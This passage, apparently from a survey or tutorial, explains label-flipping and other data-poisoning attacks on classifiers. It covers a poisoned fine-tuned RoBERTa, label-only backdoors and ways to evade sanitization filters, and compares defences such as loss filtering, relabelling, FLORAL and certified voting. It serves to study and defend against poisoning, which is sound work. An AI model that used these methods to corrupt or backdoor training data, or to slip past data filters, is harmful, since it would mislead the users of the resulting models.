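Another catastrophic case arises when a linear model has about as many features as training examples. Only one set of weights then fits every label, and small changes in the labels cause large swings in the model's predictions. Adding more features lowers the test error again, a pattern known as double descent. A model barely flexible enough to fit wrong labels can therefore have a higher test error than a much larger model trained on the same labels.

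The evidence for neural networks points mostly to tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, until it fit every label. More data didn't remove the harm. Across their classification experiments, test error approached a straight line in the flip rate with a slope of about one, so a network that fits all its labels behaves much like the one-neighbour rule. Dimension seems to matter here too, since *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves, for a simple data distribution, that overfitting is tempered when the inputs are single numbers and benign when they have very many dimensions.

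All these results assume random noise. Wrong labels can be far from benign for the same learner when an attacker chooses them. In a nearest-neighbour vote with 21 neighbours, test error is 0.1% when labels are flipped at random and 38.2% when an attacker chooses the flips.

### Scattered and clustered flips

Image networks respond to the arrangement of wrong labels much as a k-nearest-neighbours vote does. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the labels in MNIST. A network still reached almost 100% test accuracy when they scattered the changes at random, but only about 80% when they concentrated them.

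To concentrate the flips, they trained a network on correct labels and used the activations in its next-to-last layer to divide each class into clusters of similar images. They then picked one cluster per class and gave all its images the same wrong label. New images that resembled that cluster also got the wrong label, so the loss of accuracy roughly matched the flip rate.

Drory and colleagues also found that the probabilities a network assigns to the classes tend to match the mix of training labels around the input. This explains how networks can tolerate a lot of scattered noise. Suppose someone replaces 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem with a class drawn at random from all ten. In a typical neighbourhood, 28% of the labels are still correct (the 20% left alone plus a tenth of the 80%), and each wrong class has only 8%. Accuracy stayed high until the noise approached 90%. If every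 wrong label in a class is the same, the limit drops to about 50%, where the wrong label becomes as common as the right one.

Flips that depend on the input can do harm at much lower rates. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022), a network with two hidden layers learned to classify artificial points in up to ten classes. Its accuracy fell significantly with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, if the flips were mostly far from the true boundaries and went to the most plausible wrong class. Oyen and colleagues explain that such flips can create a boundary where there was none.

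The 2015 SVM experiments by Xiao and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they flipped the labels farthest from the boundary in linearly separable data, an RBF-kernel SVM made only one more mistake on 800 test examples. They suggest that flips far from the boundary may generally have little effect on non-linear SVMs.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of flipped labels depends on the local majority rather than the distance from the boundary. Distant flips can create a new boundary if they outnumber the correct labels around them in a region where new inputs also fall. Otherwise, a flexible classifier either ignores them or bends its boundary around them. The 2012 experiments flipped 20% of the labels instead of 10%, and farthest-first did far more damage there on a similar pattern, perhaps because the flips had reached a local majority.

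ALFA's objective works poorly for choosing flips against such a flexible learner. The learner can fit S′ well whichever labels are flipped, so the fit no longer distinguishes harmful flips from harmless ones. Apart from the complexity penalty, the objective then favours the same flips as farthest-first, as it does in ALFA's first round.

### What networks learn first

Even a network that can fit every wrong label fits the correct ones first. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that, early in training, a sufficiently large network stays close to its starting weights and fits only the correct labels. This holds even if a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. With enough further training, the same network fits the wrong labels perfectly.

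The network learns the correct labels first because they outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 similar images have flipped labels. At the start of training, all 100 push the network's output for such images with about equal strength, 80 towards the correct class and 20 towards the wrong one, so the network learns to predict the correct class. Once it does so confidently, the 80 correctly labelled images have little loss left and contribute little to the updates. The 20 mislabelled images now have a large loss and dominate the updates, so the network begins to learn them as exceptions.

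While the network predicts the correct labels, its error on S′ stays near η. If the learner stops training at this point, the attack fails and the training loss is high. The loss falls towards zero only once the network starts to memorise the wrong labels.

Mallinar and colleagues recorded training and test loss as a network learned to predict a number whose true value was always 1, after adding random noise with a variance of 1 to the training labels. At first both losses fell, and the network soon predicted almost as well as possible. Once the training loss dropped below the noise level, the network could reduce it further only by fitting noise. From then on the training loss kept falling, while the test loss rose and then settled at a higher level. They also trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs of house numbers, using randomly flipped labels. As the training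 set grew, networks whose training was stopped early approached zero test error, while networks that fitted every label did not.

The learner needs held-out data to decide when to stop training, and those labels may be wrong too. Random flips don't distort this decision if there is enough held-out data. With two classes and each label flipped with probability η < 1/2, a classifier whose true error is e has an expected measured error of η + (1 − 2η)e, which is lowest where e is lowest. Clustered flips are more harmful because held-out data from the same contaminated source can contain the same clusters, and a classifier that has learned them then has a lower measured error.

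Clustered flips also defeat early stopping more directly. If the attacker flips 20 labels in a group of 30 similar images, the wrong class is the majority from the start, so the network learns it first. It memorises the ten correct labels later, as exceptions, so stopping early would preserve the attack.

### A fine-tuned language model

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* tests chosen label flips on RoBERTa, a language model that learns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacker trains the model on correct labels, measures how much small changes in the model's input affect the loss on each training review, and flips the labels of the reviews whose loss is most affected. The learner then fine-tunes a fresh copy on the 20,000 reviews for three passes through the data. The results are averages over five runs, and "peak" is the highest test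 accuracy during training.

| Labels flipped | Peak test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 0.282 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 0.231 |
| 25% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 0.365 |
| 30% | 86.8% | 83.6% | 0.428 |
| 35% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 0.496 |
| 40% | 77.9% | 77.2% | 0.551 |

Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 40% reduced it by almost 14. At 10%, test loss fell from 0.282 to 0.231 even though the model made slightly more mistakes, so an attacker trying to maximise test loss would have done better to flip no labels. The contradictory labels probably made the model less confident, so each mistake added less to the loss.

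Early stopping would have helped only a little. It would have helped most at 30% flips, where stopping at peak accuracy would have saved about 3 of the 7.5 points lost. At 40%, it would have saved less than 1 of the 14 points lost. Most of the loss was already present when accuracy peaked, as one would expect if the chosen flips formed local majorities instead of scattered exceptions. However, there is no run with random flips for comparison, and at 40% even random flips leave the correct labels only a narrow majority.

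The experiment's published results also don't include training loss, so it is unclear how well RoBERTa fitted the flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, its final test error was 22.8%, far below the 40% or so expected under the slope-one pattern for a network that fits every label. Three passes over the data may have been too few to memorise 8,000 wrong labels, in which case training loss was high as well as test loss.

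## Why a low training loss can hide the wrong labels

A defender who receives S′ doesn't know which labels are wrong, if any. A common response is to train a classifier on all the data, discard the examples it fits worst, and retrain on the rest. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, this loss filter discards the 5% of each class with the highest loss. The reasoning is that a wrong label contradicts the pattern in the surrounding data, so a classifier that has learned the pattern will fit that label badly.

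The classifier used to measure the loss has also learned from the wrong labels. If it still predicts the correct class for a flipped example, the example's margin, computed with the wrong label, is negative and its hinge loss is above 1. If it predicts the wrong label, the loss is below 1 and may be zero. Correctly labelled examples also have a loss above 1 if the decision boundary has moved and left them on the wrong side.

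A filter that discards every loss above 1 therefore removes exactly the examples in S′ whose labels differ from the classifier's predictions. Some of those labels are wrong, and the others are correct. All the remaining labels match the classifier's predictions, so if the attack has already moved the boundary, the filter removes the correct labels that are evidence against the new boundary.

### The filter on ten inputs

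Suppose the filter discards whichever examples have the largest loss, including ties, as long as that loss is above zero. In the ten-input example it gives these results:

| Labels flipped | Learner | Examples discarded | Clean error before | Clean error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | linear SVM | 10 (wrong label) | up to 10% | 0% |
| 9 and 10 | counts errors | 9 and 10 (wrong labels) | 0% | 0% |
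| 6 and 7 | either | none | 20% | 20% |
| 7 and 8 | counts errors | 6 (correct label) | 30% | 30% |
| 9 and 10 | linear SVM | 6, 7 and 8 (correct labels) | 50% | 50% |

The filter repairs the classifier only in the first row. With a large C and only the label of 10 flipped, the SVM learns the score 0.5x − 3, which puts the boundary on the input 6. The wrong label has moved the boundary, but the SVM still doesn't fit that label, so the mislabelled example has a loss of 3. No other example has a loss above 1. Once the filter discards the mislabelled example, the boundary returns to 5.5.

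In the second row, the filter finds both wrong labels, but those labels had done no harm. In the last two rows, it discards only correct labels. Without the example at 6, the cut after 8 fits all nine remaining labels, so the data look clean.

ALFA favours these hard-to-filter flips because its objective rewards a good fit to the wrong labels. Those labels would have a high loss under the original classifier, but the defender doesn't have that classifier. Filtering is even harder when a network fits every label in S′, because all the losses are then close to zero.

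### Poison designed to have a low loss

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built attacks to get past the loss filter and four other filters. Two of the four measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class, one measures the distance to its nearest neighbours, and one checks whether it fits the main directions of variation in the data. These are not label-contamination attacks, because they add new examples instead of flipping existing labels.

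Their strongest attack added examples equal to 3% of the clean data and raised a linear SVM's test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The researchers ran the filters one at a time, and each figure is the error with the filter that protected the SVM best. The filters failed because they discarded the wrong examples, even though they discarded more than the attacker had added.

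The attack gets past the loss filter by using decoy parameters, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang describe as having "high test error but low training error". They find these parameters by training on the clean data together with mislabelled copies of test examples. As the added examples pull the model towards the decoy, the loss on those examples falls. The researchers conclude that poisoned points need not have a high loss under the poisoned model.

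Placing the added examples close together also helps the attacker. A model that fits one of them will fit the others too, which lowers the training loss more than fitting an isolated example would. An attacker who controls only labels can't create such a group, but can flip the labels of examples that already lie close together.

To get past the loss filter, an attacker needs a good guess at how the defender trains the model. The researchers planned their attacks against an SVM trained to its exact optimum with the hinge loss. When the defender used the logistic loss instead, or made a single pass over the data, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, while the other four filters improved little. The loss filter may therefore be worth running, but a low loss is weak evidence that a label is correct.

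### When a stronger penalty makes things worse

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested whether a stronger complexity penalty helps the defender. They prepared attacks on the Enron dataset for one penalty strength, then varied the defender's penalty from a tenth of that strength to ten times it. When the defender filtered examples by their distance from the class centre, test error generally rose as the penalty grew. This filter discards the same examples regardless of the model, so the increase must have come from training.

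Weakening the penalty helped more against some attacks than others. At the weakest setting, test error was below 10% under one attack but still 22% under another. A stronger penalty made the model fit some of the poison worse, so the loss filter could catch more of it.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang explain this finding by arguing that a heavily penalised model has more difficulty fitting the poison and the clean data together, and that test error rises when it fits the clean data badly. The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger lies in fitting the poison, because a heavily penalised model fits less of everything and should then be safer.

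The earlier count of errors supports them. In that count, the clean training error was a (wrong labels fitted) plus b (correct labels not fitted). Added examples are not part of S, so fitting them adds nothing to a, and they can cause errors on S only through b. A flexible model may be able to fit the added examples and still fit every correct label. Fitting flipped labels does add to a, but an attack can push the clean training error above η only if the learner also fails to fit some correct labels.

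Mohgaonkar and colleagues recommend a strong penalty (a small C) against flipped labels. They argue that it reduces the influence of individual labels, though it also lowers accuracy somewhat. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* (Roli, 2017) proposes a different penalty. An SVM's decisions depend only on its support vectors, the training examples with non-zero weight. The infinity-norm penalty increases their number and evens out their contributions, so each wrong label has less influence. This significantly improved security in a malware-detection task.

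The nearest-neighbour vote suggests how both sides could be right. With 21 neighbours, an attacker has to flip 11 labels to change a unanimous vote, whereas with one neighbour a single flip is enough. But when the attacker can flip 20% of the labels and the inputs are evenly spaced, chosen flips cause almost twice as much error with 21 neighbours as with one. Spreading influence over many labels protects against an attacker who can flip only a few, but it can increase the damage from one who can flip enough to form a majority in whole neighbourhoods. Linear models complicate this further because inputs far from the boundary have so much leverage, and no value of C protects the linear SVM from the flips at 9 and 10.

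### A small set of trusted labels

If the defender has some examples whose labels are certainly correct, the most direct remedy is to keep them out of training and measure the classifier's error on them. This estimates the test error, which the training loss doesn't measure.

A hundred trusted examples are enough to reveal a severe attack. When ALFA raised an SVM's test error from 3.2% to 32.4%, a trusted set of that size would have shown about 32 mistakes instead of three. Subtle damage is much harder to detect, because with 100 examples and a true error of 10%, the measured error is typically off by about 3 percentage points. RoBERTa's performance dropped by 0.8 points when 10% of its labels were flipped. To detect that drop, a defender would need about 5,000 trusted examples and would also have to know how well the model would have done with clean labels.

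Even a clear warning doesn't show which labels are wrong. Reject on Negative Impact, an early defence that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang describe, tries to find them by testing examples individually. It trains one model on the trusted data and another on the same data plus one untrusted example, and rejects the example if the two models differ significantly. Paudice and colleagues point out that measuring each example's impact scales poorly to large data sets. This method can also miss labels that do harm only in combination.

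A defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that and ignore the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang left open whether a defender with only a small amount could defeat an attacker without also rejecting unusual but genuine examples. Relying on trusted data also fails if the attacker has tampered with it.

### Relabelling by neighbours

A defender can also compare each label with the labels of nearby examples, without training a classifier first. Paudice and colleagues find each training example's k nearest neighbours, not counting the example itself. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold, they give the example that label. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

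An aggressive attacker is expected to flip labels far from the boundary, where most neighbours will still have correct labels, so relabelling points to match their neighbours should undo many of these flips. Near the boundary, relabelling will also change some correct labels, but this is expected to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm.

They tested the defence against their own greedy attack, which had increased a linear classifier's test error up to sixfold when 20% of the labels were flipped. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its clean level on the breast cancer and spam data, and rose only slightly on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. Larger values of k worked better against many flips, and smaller values against few. The researchers chose k using 100 trusted validation examples,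 as many as they had for training, so the defence still needs some correct labels.

It also relies on wrong labels being a local minority. A simple version changes a point's label when its two nearest neighbours both have the opposite label. If the attacker flips only the label at 10, this rule corrects it. If the attacker flips the labels at 7 and 8, the rule changes only the correct +1 at 6. The data then fit the cut after 8 perfectly, and the clean error stays at 30%. The loss filter makes the same mistake on those flips, although this rule does not use the loss.

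### Where to look for the neighbours

For images, the result also depends on how the defender measures similarity. Pixel values are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so defenders usually compare the features that a trained network computes. If the network was trained on S′, those features may reflect the wrong labels.

Dey and Islam measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in October 2026. The attack was a label-only backdoor, which flipped 3% of the labels to make a network misclassify images that carry a particular pattern. The audit gave each image a suspicion score equal to the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. The researchers changed only the features, not the labels or the scoring method. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped example scores higher than a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

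| Features used to find neighbours | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| First network's design, trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

These figures are for a backdoor that makes the network classify dogs as cats. The last row, which uses the correct labels, is a control, because a defender who had those labels would not need an audit. It rules out the explanation that features learned from labels are always bad for finding wrong ones. In the first row, training has moved images with flipped labels towards the class they were given, so their labels now match those of their neighbours. Fitting the wrong labels therefore hides them in the network's features as well as in its loss.

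After scoring the labels, the defender discards the suspicious examples and retrains. Dey and Islam judged each audit by how well the retrained network performed, and compared theirs with SPECTRE, a defence that looks for outliers in the poisoned network's features. On a backdoor that makes the network classify trucks as deer, SPECTRE reduced the attack's success rate from over 99% to 0.97%, with a clean accuracy of 90.94%, but it discarded 20% of every class. An audit that compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average of each class discarded only 6%, and gave a higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate.

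Better detection didn't always produce a safer network. The rival method Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than this audit on two of the four class pairs. But on the dog-to-cat pair, retraining after Confident Learning produced a network 2.6 times as vulnerable to the backdoor as retraining after this audit did. Catching more wrong labels also stopped helping after a certain point. This is a reason to be careful with any defence tested only by counting the flipped labels it finds.

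The audit needs a public network that represents the inputs well, which is easier to find for photographs than for malware records. On three harder class pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived the audit. An attacker who knew how the audit scored images could choose label flips that it would miss, and Dey and Islam don't claim that it stops such attackers. They also tested it only against backdoors, which leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so its performance against flips meant to raise overall error is unknown.

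### Training against label flips

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* proposes FLORAL, a defence that trains a kernel SVM while repeatedly flipping the labels that most influence the model. It doesn't try to identify the wrong labels before training.

In each round, FLORAL ranks the training examples by their learned weights, which show how strongly each one affects the boundary. It flips the labels of a random half of a top-ranked group, then adjusts the weights by one small step to fit the altered labels. The next round starts again from the labels the learner received and chooses new flips. Because the most influential labels keep changing, the SVM can't rely heavily on a small number of them. If one of those labels was already wrong, flipping it restores the correct one. On the Moon data, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the attacker's flips this way.

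The researchers compared it with an ordinary SVM and with the neighbour relabelling of Paudice and colleagues, using an RBF kernel throughout. These are final test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Data set | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Relabelling, then SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 88.1% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Moon | 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
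| Moon | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 10% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 25% | 83.0% | 74.1% | 79.5% |
| IMDB reviews | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 70.6% |

FLORAL has the highest accuracy in every row with flipped labels and loses almost no accuracy on clean data. Its advantage is largest on Moon with 20% of the labels flipped, where it beats the ordinary SVM by more than 9 points. Its final accuracy against alfa-tilt was 82.4% on Moon at a 25% flip rate, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary SVM. The MNIST comparison may favour FLORAL, since those flips came from the same selection rule that it trains against.

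Relabelling worked well on MNIST with 10% of labels flipped, but on the film reviews with 40% flipped it did much worse than no defence. It used 1,000 neighbours there, and the attacker had chosen which labels to flip, so wrong labels may have been the majority in many neighbourhoods.

FLORAL's own contribution is also hardest to see on the film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL scored more than 9 points above RoBERTa's 77.2%, but the ordinary SVM gained almost 9 of those points without adversarial training. Both SVMs used features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and it's unclear from the paper whether that fine-tuning used the correct labels. If it did, the features contained information that a real defender wouldn't have, as in the control that Dey and Islam ran.

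The defender must also choose how many labels FLORAL flips in each round. Fewer flips worked better on clean data and more flips on heavily poisoned data, but a defender doesn't know which kind of data they have. For Moon, the researchers report the best setting at each flip rate. They also caution that the defence may not work equally well against other attacks.

### Guarantees for individual predictions

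A certificate is a proof that no attacker could have changed a particular prediction by flipping up to a given number of labels. It doesn't depend on finding the flips or on guessing how the attacker chose them.

The defender can calculate a guarantee for a prediction from S′, the training set they received, alone. Suppose no set of up to 200 flips to the received labels would change the prediction for a new input. If the attacker changed at most 200 labels, changing them back wouldn't alter the prediction, so the classifier trained on the original labels would have predicted the same class.

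We can get such a guarantee by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a classifier on each and letting them vote. The division has to ignore the labels, so that each flip can affect only one classifier. Suppose nine classifiers vote 7 to 2. An attacker has to change three votes to reverse the result. If we know nothing else about the classifiers, we must assume that a single flip could change a classifier's vote, so the guarantee covers only two flips.

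Mohgaonkar and colleagues improved on this in April 2026 by calculating how many flips it would take to change each classifier's vote. If every classifier in the example needs 50 flips, the attacker needs 150, and the guarantee covers 149. When the numbers differ between classifiers, the attacker would start with the votes that take the fewest flips to change. Finding the combination of votes that takes the fewest flips in total is a version of the knapsack problem, which their method solves quickly enough to use on standard image data.

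This changes how many parts the defender should split the training data into. Earlier methods needed many parts to get a useful guarantee, but each classifier then had few labels to learn from and was easy to change. On CIFAR-10 with 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against any 219 label flips. With 1,000 parts, that number fell to 173. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had better guarantees than the classifiers' vote.

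The proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's outputs differ from the theoretical ones, but the difference shrinks as the network gets wider. The method also assumes the inputs are trustworthy, because it starts from features that another network learned from the images without using labels.

The guarantees cover few label flips compared with the attacks in most experiments. On CIFAR-10, 219 flips are about 0.4% of the training labels, whereas the SVM attacks usually flipped 10% or 20%. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct, since the original classifier may have made the same mistake.

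## How altering inputs after training differs

A certificate against label flips gives no protection from an attacker who waits until training is over and then alters the input. This is an evasion attack. The classifier f is already fixed, and the attacker takes one input x with correct label y and looks for a small change δ that raises the loss on it:

maximise over δ: V(y, f(x + δ))

subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

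Here ε limits the size of the change. For images, a common limit is 8 of each pixel's 255 brightness steps, which is too little for people to notice. The correct label is still y because the change is not supposed to affect what the input is. For example, an advertisement is still spam after the spammer misspells a word in it. The model is already trained, so the attacker solves one optimisation problem instead of two nested ones.

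*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier's adversarial error as the share of fresh examples for which the classifier gets the wrong class on some input within the allowed distance of the original. The original input is itself within that distance, so the adversarial error is never lower than the ordinary test error, and it can be much higher.

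### One prediction or every later one

In the ten-input example, the linear SVM trained on correct labels has the score 2x − 11 and its boundary at 5.5. The input 6 has a score of 1 and no hinge loss. If an attacker moves it to 5.4, the score falls to −0.2, the prediction changes to −1 and the loss rises to 1.2. The other nine predictions, the training loss and the loss on anyone else's inputs stay the same. With ε = 0.6, the attacker could change the predictions for 5 and 6 but no others, so the adversarial error on the ten inputs is 20% while the ordinary error is 0%.

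Flipping the labels of 7 and 8 before training makes the error-counting learner cut after 8 instead of after 5. If it puts the cut at 8.5, every later input between 5.5 and 8.5 gets the wrong class, whoever submits it. An attacker using evasion would have to move an input of 7 by more than 1.5 to get the same result, and would have to alter each further input separately.

| | Label contamination | Evasion |
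|---|---|---|
| When it happens | before or during training | after training |
| What changes | some training labels, and through them the classifier | one input at a time |
| What stays fixed | all inputs, and the labels used for testing | the classifier and its training data |
| What limits the attacker | the number or cost of flips | the size of the change to each input |
| Who is affected | anyone whose inputs fall where the predictions have changed | whoever relies on the prediction for the altered input |
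| Training loss | low if the learner can fit the wrong labels | unchanged |
| Ordinary test loss | rises if the attack works | unchanged |
| Loss on attacked inputs | does not apply, since new inputs arrive unaltered | rises |

High test loss combined with low training loss therefore describes only the first column. Testing the classifier on trusted examples can reveal a severe label attack but not evasion, because under evasion the classifier still does well on unaltered inputs.

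### Causative and exploratory attacks

The older names for this distinction, causative and exploratory, come from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Label contamination is a causative attack because it influences learning through control over training data. Evasion is an exploratory attack because it exploits a classifier's mistakes without affecting its training.

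Like a label attack, evasion breaks the assumption that training data and later data come from the same distribution, but it does so by changing the inputs the model receives after training.

Causative attacks include more than label contamination. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't distinguish the two, so once it has learned that the harmless message is legitimate, it may let the spam through. The spammer changes no labels, and the attack relies on the filter training on a correctly labelled message.

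Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along two further axes. Integrity attacks get harmful inputs accepted, while availability attacks deny service, usually by getting harmless inputs blocked. Targeted attacks concern a particular input, while indiscriminate attacks concern a broad class of inputs. An attack that maximises test loss is indiscriminate, but it fits neither the integrity nor the availability category well, because accepting harmful inputs and blocking harmless ones both add to the loss. Vasu and colleagues call their label attack a causative availability attack, using "availability" to mean that the system stops working properly for legitimate users.

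Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the current NIST terms. They classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as classifiers, their index lists data poisoning under availability violations and evasion under integrity violations. Timing and goal are still separate questions, because the index also puts targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning under integrity, although both take place before the model is in use. Clean-label poisoning, which corrupts training without false labels, appears under both headings. (NIST has since posted a notice of an error on the page where this index begins.)

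### Near the boundary or far from it

For a linear classifier with weights w, the smallest change that moves an input x to the boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, which is 0.5 for the input 6 and 4.5 for the input 10. A change of size ε can lower an input's margin by at most ε‖w‖, so it causes new errors only among inputs whose original margin was at most ε‖w‖. Evasion therefore works best on inputs close to the boundary.

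Flipped labels, by contrast, add most to the loss when the points are far from the boundary. This is why flipping the labels at 9 and 10 ruined the linear SVM, even though those two inputs are among the hardest to push across the boundary. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* also notes that points near the boundary are the least robust to changed inputs, while mislabelled points can move the boundary whether they are near it or far from it.

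Distance from the boundary doesn't make a flip useful on its own, though, since the same two flips had no effect on the error-counting learner. The paper's attack on the Moon data flips labels far from a linear classifier's boundary. Its defence, FLORAL, instead trains on flipped labels for the examples that most influence the boundary; the paper's reason is that the farthest flips are easy to spot. An evasion attacker can measure the distance to an existing boundary, whereas a label attacker has to predict where the boundary will be after training.

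### Why adversarial training doesn't protect the labels

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the learner trains on the worst allowed version of each input:

minimise over f: Σ max V(yᵢ′, f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), where the maximum is over all changes with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum varies the input but keeps the label yᵢ′ fixed. If that label is wrong, the learner is trained to predict the wrong class for the example and for every input within ε of it. With the labels of 6 and 7 flipped and ε = 0.4, a boundary at 7.5 is at least 0.5 from every training input. No allowed perturbation moves a training input across that boundary, so the learner ends up with a classifier that is robust to these perturbations but misclassifies 6 and 7.

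Adversarial training can help against scattered label flips. When a wrong label has correctly labelled neighbours close by, the regions around them overlap and the learner can't fit them all. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST digits random labels and trained the same network with ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 training examples unfitted, and 994 of those had random labels. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so roughly 8,000 labels must have been wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

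Chosen flips are harder to resist. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* includes a network trained against altered inputs among its comparisons on the Moon data. These are final test accuracies on clean labels, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary network | Network trained against altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
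| 10% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| 15% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The defence helped by several points when 15% or 20% of the labels were flipped, but hardly at all at 10% or 25%. At 25%, both networks had lost about 31 points.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data. Sanyal and colleagues found that it fails to fit rare but correctly labelled images along with mislabelled ones, since both look like exceptions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8% when adversarial training allowed small changes to the images, and to 81.6% when it allowed larger ones.

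### Models that read labelled examples when they predict

The contrast between the two attacks depends on training ending before prediction begins. That separation is less clear for tabular foundation models, which developers train once on a large collection of tables. A user then supplies labelled rows, called the context, and a new row to classify. The model predicts the new row's label from the context without changing its weights.

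Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested both attacks on two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models classified network traffic as malicious or harmless in two data sets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, with 2,000 context rows and 1,000 test rows per run.

For the label attack, the researchers relabelled malicious context rows as harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL both still had over 99% accuracy at a 10% poisoning level. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 had 98.9% and TabICL 88.2%. The results on N-BaIoT were similar, at 99.6% and 86.9%. TabICL's accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points. The researchers describe this attack as the simplest baseline, so label flips chosen by optimisation might do more harm.

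For evasion, they trained a small network to imitate each model's predicted probabilities, used it to find harmful changes to test rows, and tried those changes on the real model. They also added random noise of the same maximum size, to check whether the model was vulnerable to aimed changes in particular or to any change of that size. On N-BaIoT, the share of TabPFN-2.5's correct predictions that changed was up to 54 percentage points higher under the attack than under noise. On CIC-IDS2017, the gap for TabICL was 35 points at the smallest maximum size but under 1 point at the largest, where noise changed almost as many correct predictions as the attack did. The attack could change every feature freely, so some of the altered rows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

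XGBoost, a conventional model made of decision trees, was about as easy to evade as the other two. Its accuracy stayed at 99.8% in the label experiment only because the researchers trained it on the correct labels as a control, so that result is not evidence that XGBoost resists wrong labels.

It's not obvious what "training loss" should mean for the two foundation models. One candidate is the loss from their original training, but that was over before the attacker arrived and no context can change it. Another is the loss on the context rows, which someone could measure by asking the model to classify each of them. Nassiri and colleagues don't report this figure, and the model doesn't minimise it when it reads a context. If F is the fixed model, the poisoned classifier is simply f′(x) = F(x, S′), and the attacker's problem becomes:

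maximise over z: Σ V(y, F(x, S′)), summed over the test examples

subject to the same budget for flips as before.

In the bilevel problem, training loss is low because the learner minimises it, but no such minimisation takes place when an attacker alters inputs after training. The model's predictions might agree with the wrong labels in its context or contradict them, and test loss can be high in either case.

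The context and the new row are both inputs to F, so an attack on the training data can also be seen as an attack on inputs. The remaining difference is that a wrong label in the context can influence every row classified with that context, while a changed row influences only its own prediction.

### Altered training inputs with correct labels

An attacker can also alter inputs before training and leave the labels correct. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as a way for people to protect their photographs from companies that collect them to train models. The owner adds faint noise to each photograph before posting it, and a network trained on the altered photographs should fail on ordinary ones.

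Evasion noise raises the loss. Huang and colleagues do the opposite and look for noise that lowers it:

minimise over f and all δᵢ: Σ V(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

If the network could train freely, it would fit the photographs by itself, leaving little error for the noise to reduce. The procedure therefore gives the network only a few training steps between updates of the noise and stops once the error is low enough. A network that later trains on these images can reach a low loss by using the noise and learns little about what they show. Ordinary photographs lack the noise, so almost nothing the network learned helps it with them.

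On CIFAR-10, noise made separately for each image cut a network's test accuracy from 94.8% to 19.9%, and noise with one pattern per class cut it to 16.4%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the per-class noise cut accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result of such methods as high training accuracy with test accuracy at chance level.

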